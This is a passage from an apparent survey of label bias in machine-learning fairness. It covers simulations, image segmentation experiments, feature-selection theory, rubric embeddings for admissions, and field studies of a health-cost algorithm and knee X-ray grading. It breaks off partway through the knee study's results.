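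Favier and colleagues then ran their own simulations, with equal success rates and several standard interventions. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model that predicts each person's group, was the most accurate when labels were changed but did poorly when people were missing. Reweighing did worse than expected even when people were missing, where in theory it should work. Favier and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights. Another method, which adjusts each feature separately, seemed hardly affected by growing bias. They think this may be because they had also generated each feature separately, so the simulation happened to suit the method.

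Their theory also offers a check that needs no true labels. In one of their invented datasets, the recorded successes are as follows:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

Men and women can't truly succeed at the same rate in this data if the only errors are random within each sex. Every man with a doctorate has a recorded success and no man with a bachelor's degree has one, so there can have been no random errors among the men. Their true success rate is therefore 45 out of 63, or 71 per cent. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have recorded successes, so at most a third of all the women's successes can have gone unrecorded. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41 per cent.

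A different pair of assumptions does fit. If men and women with the same degree succeed at the same rate, and the records have lost a third of the women's successes at random, the women's recorded rate should be two-thirds of the men's at every degree level, and it is. Favier and colleagues call this equality between men and women with the same degree "We're All Equal", although Friedler and colleagues had used the name for equality between whole groups. The check is less useful with real data, because it requires the exact success rate for each kind of file, and a few unusual people can determine the result. It also does not test for errors that depend on the file.

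### Recovery with limited data

The theorem that equal opportunity can restore the best classifier assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested a version of it for equalized odds. They simulated a population in which each person had three features and a fifth of people belonged to the smaller group. They reversed 40 per cent of all labels at random, then removed successes from the smaller group. The theorem's conditions held at every level of bias. Averaged over these levels, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 84 per cent of test cases after training on 300 examples, 94 per cent after 3,000 and 98 per cent after 30,000.

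With 300 examples and nine-tenths of the smaller group's successes missing, agreement within that group was only 64 per cent. With 3,000 examples, the constraint made things worse if no more than a fifth of the successes were missing. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to help. Their choice of noise must partly explain why a model with seven parameters needed 30,000 examples, though. Few colleges would record two outcomes in five wrongly, and cleaner labels would make the pattern easier to learn.

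They then violated the theorem's assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples. The best classifier accepted half of the smaller group. When the researchers raised its acceptance rate in the larger group from 50 to 80 per cent, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42 per cent of the smaller group, less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Equalized odds ruled out the best classifier because its true positive rates were then 86 per cent in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller one.

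Unequal label noise caused a similar failure. The larger group's labels were wrong 40 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied the smaller group's error rate from zero to 45 per cent. Agreement fell as the difference between the two rates grew. In most of these tests, the smaller group had the more accurate labels. A college that corrected only group B's records, and not group A's, could therefore make its constrained model worse, because the best classifier would look too successful in group B.

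Akpinar and colleagues also set one feature to zero for some of the smaller group. Agreement within the group stayed above 95 per cent at most levels, but fell to 63.5 per cent when the feature was missing for everyone in it. The missing feature was the most informative one for that group. Their coefficients imply that the best possible rule based on the other two features agrees with the best classifier 63 per cent of the time, so the drop came from the lost information, which the constraint could not replace. At lower levels, the test was also easier than many real cases because the features were missing only during training, whereas a college that lacks transcripts for some applicants will still lack them when it decides whom to admit.

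### Errors near the cut-off

In all these simulations, the label errors were random within each group, but real errors may fall mostly on borderline cases. For instance, a harsh marker is more likely to fail a student who deserved a bare pass than one who deserved top marks.

The lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, first published in 2023, add a known bias to the recorded outcomes. Each of 100,000 applicants has a salary and lives in one of four city zones. Salary, zone and random noise determine an applicant's true creditworthiness score, and applicants with scores above a cut-off repay. The recorded outcome uses a second score, which is the true score plus more noise, minus a fixed penalty for women. The penalty represents bank clerks being more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. The researchers trained a model on the recorded outcomes, then changed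 its thresholds to meet different fairness constraints.

Accuracy against the true outcomes fell steadily as the penalty grew. Demographic parity removed the gaps between groups, but constraints that used the recorded outcome did not. This reverses the theoretical ranking, which favoured equal opportunity.

To see how this happens in the college example, suppose a student's performance is a score based on the application file plus an equally variable element of chance. Both are normally distributed, with the same distributions in each group. Students succeed if their performance is above average. The college's best rule is to accept everyone with an above-average file, which admits half of each group and 75 per cent of its true successes. But the records count 30 per cent of group B's successes as failures. In one case these are chosen at random, and in the other they are the successes who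 performed least well, as would happen if the pass mark were higher for group B. The college keeps the correct rule for group A and adjusts only group B's.

| Rule for group B | Random errors: accepted, true positive rate | Shifted pass mark: accepted, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 29%, 49% | 29%, 50% |
| Equal opportunity on the records | 50%, 75% | 42%, 66% |
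| Demographic parity | 50%, 75% | 50%, 75% |

With random errors, the correct rule passes the equal opportunity check, as before. A shift removes group B's borderline successes, who tend to have weaker files. The correct rule accepts 83 per cent of those who remain, compared with 75 per cent in group A, so it appears to favour group B. To satisfy equal opportunity, the college has to raise group B's bar above the correct level. The constraint still reduces the true gap from 25 to 9 points, but the college would believe it had closed the gap completely.

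Demographic parity works in both columns because the errors change only the cutoff for group B's applicants, not their order. It no longer works if the errors also change the order. In another version of the lending simulation, clerks penalised women with salaries below the median and favoured women with higher salaries. Demographic parity then equalised acceptance rates but had little effect on the other gaps, because the model ranked the women wrongly.

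Removing sex from the model closed the gaps in both versions. Without it, the model could not learn that clerks treated women differently, and in this simulation, conveniently, neither salary nor zone predicted an applicant's sex. The same intervention did harm in a simulation of college admissions, where the labels were correct but a test understated one group's skills by a fixed amount. A model given each applicant's group learned to add the missing points back, with a slight loss of accuracy. Without that information, the model treated the biased scores as correct, and gaps appeared on every measure.

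### Corrupted outlines in pictures

In an experiment on 30,000 celebrity photographs, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* applied the same design to neural networks. The researchers kept the men's outlines as they were and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the area inside both the predicted and correct outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. The table gives the gap in overlap between men and women, in percentage points, for the two levels of corruption reported earlier and for complete corruption.

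| Share of women's outlines corrupted | Gap measured on the corrupted outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | about 2.6 | 21.0 |

When half of the women's outlines were wrong, the model still drew most of their faces fairly well, so its outlines didn't match the corrupted half of the records. When all were wrong in the same way, the model learned to draw women's faces too small, and its outlines matched the records again. Favier and colleagues point out a similar reversal in Wick and colleagues' results, where the uncorrected model's score on the biased labels fell as the bias grew, then rose once the labels depended almost entirely on group membership.

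*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes an audit for finding wrong labels. A model is trained on part of the data, and the audit flags places in the rest where the model's confident predictions differ from the recorded outline. The flagged share of the area in women's pictures rose from 3 per cent without corruption to 9 per cent with a quarter of the outlines corrupted and 15 per cent with half. The audit also correctly showed that the outlines were too small. But the signal weakened when every woman's outline was wrong, which is when the college, or a hospital, would most need the audit.

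The researchers compared several kinds of intervention on the faces and on pictures of skin lesions. Fairness constraints penalise differences between groups in the model's predictions. Alignment methods try to make the network represent pictures from both groups in the same way, and noise-robust training reduces the influence of labels that look wrong. Each table cell shows the true gap, then the average overlap, when half of one group's outlines are corrupted.

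| Method | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.5, 93.1% | 19.6, 81.7% |
| Demographic parity | 5.6, 93.0% | 13.6, 79.6% |
| Equalized odds | 5.7, 93.0% | 13.9, 79.8% |
| Adversarial alignment | 6.7, 92.4% | 13.9, 80.3% |
| Alignment by statistical distance | 6.3, 92.8% | 13.0, 80.0% |
| Noise-robust training | 6.6, 92.3% | 14.6, 80.0% |
| The researchers' method | 0.5, 96.8% | 6.7, 85.8% |

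On the faces, the constraints and alignment methods did not help, including when all the women's outlines were wrong. In that case, the researchers' method cut the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. On a third set of pictures, of cells, the differences were small, with a gap of 4.4 points without an intervention, 3.4 with demographic parity and 3.6 with the researchers' method.

On the skin pictures, the constraints narrowed the gap by about 6 points, but noise-robust training, which ignores groups, narrowed it by 5, so most of the improvement may have had nothing to do with fairness as such. Average overlap also fell by about 2 points, so the outlines for lighter skin got worse. The benchmark is also weaker here because no single outline was the correct one. Several people had outlined each lesion, some tightly and some loosely, and the researchers created the bias by giving loose outlines to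 pictures of darker skin. Even before they changed anything, their audit flagged 27 per cent of the area in pictures of darker skin and 14 per cent in pictures of lighter skin, perhaps because the lesions were harder to see on darker skin.

The paper's own method lets the network learn a separate drawing style for each group. During training, the network adjusts its internal features with one set of numbers for men and another for women. When making predictions, it uses the men's numbers for everyone, so that it draws women's faces in the style of the accurate outlines. The user has to say which group has the better labels. An automatic version picks the group whose labels the network learns more easily in the first few rounds of training. It chose correctly in every test where one group had better labels, but in the main experiment it reduced the gap on the faces only from 5.5 to 4.2 points.

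A user who checked this method against the recorded outlines would probably reject it. With half of the women's outlines corrupted, the measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 points while the true gap fell from 5.5 to 0.5. When the researchers told the same network to use the women's style for everyone, the measured gap dropped to 7.1 points but the true gap rose to 5.0, so the worse setting looked better when judged by the recorded outlines.

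A simpler alternative is to discard the suspect labels. In a smaller run with 8,000 pictures, the gap was 10.7 points without an intervention and 6.4 with the researchers' method. Training on only the 2,949 pictures of men reduced it to 1.3, and adding 200 women's or men's pictures with verified outlines at the end of ordinary training reduced it to 0.5. This suggests that, at least for faces, verifying a few labels can work better than an elaborate correction. A network that has learned to outline men's faces can outline women's as well. A college can't count on this, because what makes a strong application may differ between groups.

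The method also depends on the errors closely matching group membership. In another test, the researchers imitated four annotators with different habits, so that 85 per cent of women's outlines and 65 per cent of men's were too small. The true gap was 8.9 points, and the method reduced it only to 7.0. The gap measured on the recorded outlines was 0.7 points, too small to prompt anyone to look for a problem.

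### Group separability

A model can apply different standards to two groups only if it can tell them apart. According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Charles Jones, Mélanie Roschewitz and Ben Glocker showed in 2023 how this affects classifiers of medical images. If the groups are easy to tell apart, biased labels for one group mostly harm predictions for that group. Otherwise, the errors spread to both groups, and the same label bias may appear as a general loss of accuracy instead of a gap between them.

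Biased labels can also increase group separability, because group membership helps the model predict them. In the face experiment, a simple classifier correctly identified a person's sex from the network's internal features 93 per cent of the time when no outlines were corrupted and 98 per cent when all the women's outlines were. The distance between the average features for men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Some separation is harmless, since men's and women's faces look different.

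This may explain why alignment did so badly. Making the groups indistinguishable does not correct any label. At best, it spreads the errors more evenly, and it can discard information that the network needs. Removing sex from the lending model worked better, but in that case sex had no bearing on who really repaid. The researchers' method instead relies on the network to keep the two drawing styles apart, so that the user can choose between them.

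### Labels that people biased

A formula generated all these errors, but Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, presented a dataset in which the bias came from people. Each person in the dataset has a fair label, which records the decision they deserved, and a label from decision makers who were biased against men. A researcher can train on the biased labels and test on the fair ones. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), they explain that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Human errors may not be random or follow a uniform shift, and researchers who use them don't have to guess their form in advance.

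*ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on school performance data that have both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods that scored best on the biased labels tended to do worse on the unbiased ones, so a benchmark with only biased labels can lead researchers to choose the wrong methods. These results are stronger evidence than another simulation would be, but they come from one dataset, and different decision makers might make different mistakes.

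### What counts as the correct data

The result of such an experiment depends on which data the researchers call correct, as the lending simulations show most clearly. In a second scenario, the records were accurate, and women repaid less often because of disadvantages such as lower incomes. Demographic parity then reduced accuracy as the difference grew, whereas it had corrected the model when the difference came from errors in the records. *ProbLog4Fairness* reuses the simulations' equations and treats the two cases as a single kind of bias, because they are mathematically the same for the label.

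Researchers who add bias to real data have to start with data they can plausibly treat as unbiased, whereas in a simulation they decide what is true. Legast, Fouss and Calders chose real datasets with little recorded discrimination and added label and selection bias to them. They found that the success of an intervention also depended on other characteristics of the dataset. However, a small recorded gap between groups is only weak evidence that the records are accurate, because label bias can hide a real gap as easily as it can create a false one. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by simulating loan applications and building biases into the process that produces the data.

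Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using synthetic data unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset. They suggest that a user who knows what kind of bias is present could add more of it and work backwards from the effect. This assumes that each further increase in bias has roughly the same effect as the last. That assumption failed for the face pictures, where the measured gap widened until about half of the women's outlines were wrong and then narrowed.

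## Studies of which features to use when labels are biased

When labels are biased, a feature may predict errors in the labels instead of the true outcome, and a model trained on those labels can't separate the two. Developers usually give a model every feature they have, since it can use the features that help to predict the outcome and ignore the rest. This reasoning holds for the outcome recorded in the training data, but not necessarily for the true outcome.

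Suppose the college's two groups are the same size and perform equally well, but markers take 10 points off the first-year average of everyone in group B. A model that uses each applicant's group learns the penalty, so its predictions are right for group A and 10 points too low for group B. If the model leaves out the group and nothing else in the file reveals it, the predictions are 5 points too low for everyone. The penalty then adds 25 to the average squared error instead of 50, and it doesn't change anyone's rank. Yet the college would probably choose the model that uses the group, because it fits the recorded marks better.

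### A condition for leaving out a feature

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true label. Let Y be the true label, Y′ the recorded label, X the features that both models use, and Z the feature that might be left out. With unlimited data, the full model, which uses X and Z, predicts F = E[Y′ | X, Z], the average recorded label among people with the same X and Z. The smaller model, which uses only X, predicts S = E[Y′ | X]. S is therefore the average of F among people with the same X.

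The proof compares the two models' squared errors on the true label:

1. The full model's error minus the smaller model's is E[F²] − E[S²] − 2E[Y(F − S)], because the terms in Y² cancel.
2. Since S is the average of F among people with the same X, the first two terms equal E[(F − S)²]. This is also the amount by which Z reduces the error on the recorded label.
3. For the same reason, E[Y(F − S)] equals E[Cov(F, Y | X)], the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the true label among people with the same X.

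The difference in error is therefore

E[(F − S)²] − 2E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

The first term is positive whenever Z changes any predictions. So if the covariance is zero or negative, the smaller model is better.

The condition is simpler when the full model is linear in Z. Let c be the slope that the model learns for Z from the records, and t the slope it would learn from the true labels. The difference in error is then c(c − 2t) multiplied by the average variance of Z among people with the same X. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues say the college should leave out Z if t is zero or has the opposite sign to c. Their formula implies more broadly that leaving out Z helps whenever t is less than half of c, because a slope of zero is then closer to t than c is. If Z is group membership, the college should therefore leave it out when less than half of the recorded gap is real. For example, if group B truly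 scored 4 points lower and markers took off another 10, only 4 of the 14 recorded points would be real, so the college should still leave out group membership.

When the labels contain independent random noise, t equals c. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that in this case, given unlimited data, extra features never make predictions of the true label worse.

### Arrests and neighbourhoods

Their main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. Developers train these models on later arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has no effect on offending, the same person is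 less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore wrongly rate that person as the higher risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with normally distributed variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Offending and policing each affect arrests with a weight of 0.4, and offending persists over time. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and the other also uses the neighbourhood. The table gives the squared errors that their formulas imply as the neighbourhood's effect on offending increases. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.

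| Neighbourhood's effect on offending | Error on arrests: without, with neighbourhood | Error on offending: without, with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.98, 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.91, 0.76 | 0.94, 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.86, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.78, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.61 |

Including the neighbourhood always improves predictions of arrests. But when the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, using it to predict offending is worse than assuming that everyone is average. The rule about opposite signs applies only up to an effect on offending of about 0.09, while leaving out the neighbourhood reduces squared error up to an effect of about 0.38. Some of that reduction comes from a difference in scale, because the models are trained to predict arrests but their errors are measured against offending. If a court only needs to rank people, leaving out the neighbourhood helps up to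 an effect of about 0.28.

They then used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the full model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody knows who committed further offences, so the researchers simulated them. They set the log-odds of a new offence at

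−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ,

with ρ included only for arrests in a heavily policed district. A 30-year-old with two past arrests, for example, has a 43 per cent chance of offending again elsewhere. In a heavily policed district, the chance is 31 per cent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 per cent if it is 0.5.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who offends than to one who does not. The smaller model did better when ρ was negative, and the full model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This doesn't settle whether courts should use the neighbourhood, because ρ can't be determined from arrest records. If police concentrate on places where people with similar records actually offend more, ρ could be positive.

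In a second case, about which patients a health system might enrol in a programme of extra care, the researchers had a better label to check against. Both models predicted future medical costs. The full model used 150 predictors, and the smaller one used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, made to protect privacy. Since the researchers removed costs and demographics together, the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the full model perform worse.

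### Features that reveal the group

When label errors depend on group membership, the harmful features are often those that reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on two medical image datasets and five tabular datasets, one of which was grouped in two ways. The researchers changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data, then measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test data. They also measured group separability, defined as the AUC of a model that predicts the group from the other features.

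| Dataset and grouping | Group separability (AUC) | Gap with original labels | Gap with all the group's positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH images, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
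| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap grew most in the datasets whose features best predicted the group. Differences between datasets could have other causes, so the researchers also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the group. The changed labels then had less effect on the gap in Adult (by gender) and Folktables, the two datasets for which they plot results.

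As with medical images, a smaller gap can mean that the harm has spread to both groups. In COMPAS, German and Folktables, the changed labels also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group. Similarly, in the college example, leaving out group membership makes every prediction 5 points too low. This matters mainly if the college admits everyone above a fixed mark rather than filling a fixed number of places.

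### Text embeddings and a rubric

Removing features one at a time is impractical for a whole application file. Models often read such files as text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, the researchers instead chose which features to keep, working with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items that officers consider relevant. Of these, 335 come from transcripts (such as grades in particular subjects), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model then scored every application on each item.

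They tested the rubric on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored the applications on a scale from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true labels. To create biased labels, they added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same average from women's, with some random variation. They raised b from 0 to 2.5, so at the highest level the bias moved men and women 5 points apart. They trained models on the biased scores and admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores.

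None of the models had gender as a feature, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. A model that predicted gender from about 1,000 embedding values and some structured data had an AUC of 99.6 per cent, where 50 per cent would be chance. With the rubric, the AUC was 61.7 per cent.

To see how this affected predictions, the researchers used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns, titles and memberships of single-sex organisations. They proved that, if the label bias depends only on gender, the average difference between the predictions for the two versions is

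difference with unbiased labels + 2b × change in the predicted probability of being male.

The change in probability was 0.91 for the embeddings, and with unbiased labels the models rated the male versions 0.64 points lower. At the highest level of bias, the formula therefore predicts an advantage of about 3.9 points for men with otherwise identical applications. The measured differences broadly followed the formula.

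As b rose to 2.5, the share of women in the class admitted by the embedding models fell to almost zero. The class's average original score fell too, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women. The rubric models showed almost no difference between the male and female versions. At every level of bias, they admitted the most gender-balanced class of all the methods tested and the one with the highest original scores.

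A model that used both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only the rubric, but it predicted the original scores worse. The condition for leaving out a feature explains this. If officers base their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers, the embeddings add little information about the true score, so t is close to zero. But the embeddings also reveal gender, which predicts the bias, so c is not close to zero.

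### Why hiding gender worked less well

The researchers also tried three ways of keeping the embeddings and removing the effect of gender.

Redaction replaced names with placeholders and gendered words with neutral ones before the language model computed the embeddings. A model could still predict gender from subtler patterns in the redacted text, with an AUC of 81.3 per cent, so it could still learn the bias. Redaction automatically passes the test that compares male and female versions, because it makes the two versions identical, so a college that relied on this test alone would miss the remaining bias.

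Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application also passes the test automatically, but it admitted far fewer women than the rubric did, and a class with weaker academic preparation. The researchers trace this to the 0.64-point difference with unbiased labels, which seems to have arisen because gender was a proxy for relevant information that the embeddings missed. The difference resembles a bias against men, but the researchers found no significant gender difference in the officers' scores after adjusting for the rubric items. Averaging removed the proxy without supplying the missing information, which penalised women.

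The third method adjusted the embeddings so that no feature was correlated with gender. If it had removed all information about gender, men and women would have had equal chances of admission, whatever their qualifications. It removed only part of that information, but this still pushed admissions towards demographic parity. The admitted class had lower original scores than the rubric's class, and the predictions still differed moderately between male and female versions.

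The averaging result also applies to Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The researchers point out that a model trained on correct labels could do the same if its features left out something relevant to the job that was correlated with gender, although most people blame biased hiring records. Developers should leave out features if the records are biased, but add them if relevant information is missing.

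### Where the rubric fails

A rubric can't remove a bias that works through its own items. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants with degrees in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric models still treated male and female versions alike and admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the bias grew, the quality of the class they admitted fell, eventually below that of the embedding models' class. Degree subject is a legitimate rubric item, so the models had it as an input and learned to overvalue it. The researchers had made this easier by exempting the three subjects from the usual penalty on large weights. Labels biased against women could similarly lead a model to undervalue public service, if women do more of it.

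The main test also favours the rubric. The researchers based the rubric on the officers' scoring guide and added items when a preliminary model disagreed strongly with the officers. They then tested the rubric against the officers' scores, which they treated as correct. If the officers shared a prejudice, the rubric might reproduce it, which would raise its measured accuracy.

They partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with the first-year quantitative grades of students who enrolled in 2024. The rubric models again chose students with better grades than the embedding models did, and the gender balance changed much less as the bias grew. This is stronger evidence because the officers did not produce the grades, but it covers only people the officers admitted. The pattern also held for a bias in favour of white applicants, for a different embedding model, and for other types of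 prediction model. On prior grades and admissions test scores, the rubric did well but was not always the best.

All these tests come from one master's programme, and each new programme would need its own rubric, which takes considerable time and expertise to write. The researchers did not check whether a second language model would score the items the same way. When they shortened the rubric to random subsets of its features, the difference between male and female versions stayed near zero, but the quality of the class was lower with fewer features.

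### Extra features and separability

These results are consistent with the theorem of Dutta and colleagues that an extra feature never reduces class separability. The theorem assumes that the recorded label is the true one, and it concerns the best possible classifier. When labels are biased, an extra feature still does not make the true classes harder to separate, but a model trained on the records learns to separate the recorded classes.

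Suppose the neighbourhood has no effect on offending in the arrest simulation. If a court could train its model on offences, the model would give the neighbourhood a weight of −0.08, and predictions would improve slightly. When the court trains it on arrests, the model learns a weight of +0.37. The neighbourhood is useful in both cases, but the court can only use it correctly if it knows more about offending than the arrest records contain.

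Feature selection can't help in some cases. Suppose a test understates every group B applicant's performance by 10 points, and markers then take 10 points off the group's first-year averages. The two errors cancel in the records, so group membership appears irrelevant and the model makes the same predictions with or without it. All its predictions for group B are 10 points too low. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true label for at least some people where possible. Even a sample too small to train a model may be enough to compare sets of features.

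## Field studies of proxy labels: health costs, knee X-rays and arrests

Sometimes researchers can get a second measure of the same people or events that is closer to the construct than the label a system uses. They can then look for label bias in real data without adding any errors themselves. Suppose R is a model's score, Y′ the recorded label that it predicts, and M the second measure. The usual check asks whether people with the same R have the same average Y′ in each group, which statisticians call calibration. A field study asks the same question about M:

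average M given R in group A = average M given R in group B.

If the scores pass the first check and fail the second, the same value of the label corresponds to different values of M in the two groups. The college could run this test if an outside examiner re-marked a year's papers without seeing the names. Researchers can also skip the model and compare Y′ between people from different groups who have the same M.

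### Health costs in place of health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

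The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically. If a patient scored lower but above the 55th percentile, the patient's own doctor considered whether to enrol them. The study used scores, costs and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all of them insured. Besides cost, its main measure was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure.

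At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their blood sugar was 0.6 percentage points higher on the standard long-term test. In earlier medical research, a blood pressure difference of this size was associated with a 7.6 per cent higher death rate, and a blood sugar difference of this size with a 30 per cent higher death rate.

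The gap arises because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients but only 12 per cent higher costs. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients, even with insurance, find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work. They also suggest that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors may treat them differently. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

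### Why the usual checks would have missed it

The algorithm was almost exactly calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Better prediction would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, and a model predicts spending perfectly. A prediction of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. The model still passes calibration, equal opportunity and equalized odds, because it makes no errors on spending.

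Enforcing demographic parity would have shifted selection in the wrong direction. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Someone who looked only at these rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Parity would have reduced their share of those who qualified to 11.9 per cent, because it requires equal rates regardless of how sick each group is.

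Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the problem either. The algorithm still used each patient's past costs and procedures, which reflect the same unequal access to care. An accurate prediction of future costs also reflects that inequality, whatever the inputs.

### Training on a different label

To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the paper's best-known figure, but it does not predict what a repaired algorithm would do, because the swaps bring in only Black patients and pass over any White patients below the threshold who are just as sick.

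A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used for training | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
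|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model does best on its own label, and the three differ by only 3 to 4 percentage points on any outcome. Yet the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients, an effect that a developer who looked only at these figures could miss. The middle row also shows that some cost measures are worse proxies than others. Emergency care is expensive too, and Black patients use more of it.

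Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the paper reports P = 0.83). Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, keeping the same inputs and training process. The new label reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions, without any fairness constraint.

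In 2019 this was only a trial, and the two sides planned to include the improvement in a later version of the product. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, an American health policy organisation. The 2019 trial shows that a developer can change the label with little effort, but it doesn't show whether the tools hospitals use now have changed. A hospital can check this for its own patients using only their scores, their race and a count of their conditions.

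### X-ray grades in place of knee damage

Two of the same researchers later joined a team that studied a measure made by doctors. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a degenerative joint disease, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade might miss damage inside it. The cause affects treatment, because surgery helps only with problems in the knee itself.

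The team had X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, the pain that patients reported on a 100-point scale. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose data they had not used for training. The table gives the average gap in reported pain between groups, before and after adjusting for each measure of damage.

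| Groups compared | No adjustment | Same X-ray grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

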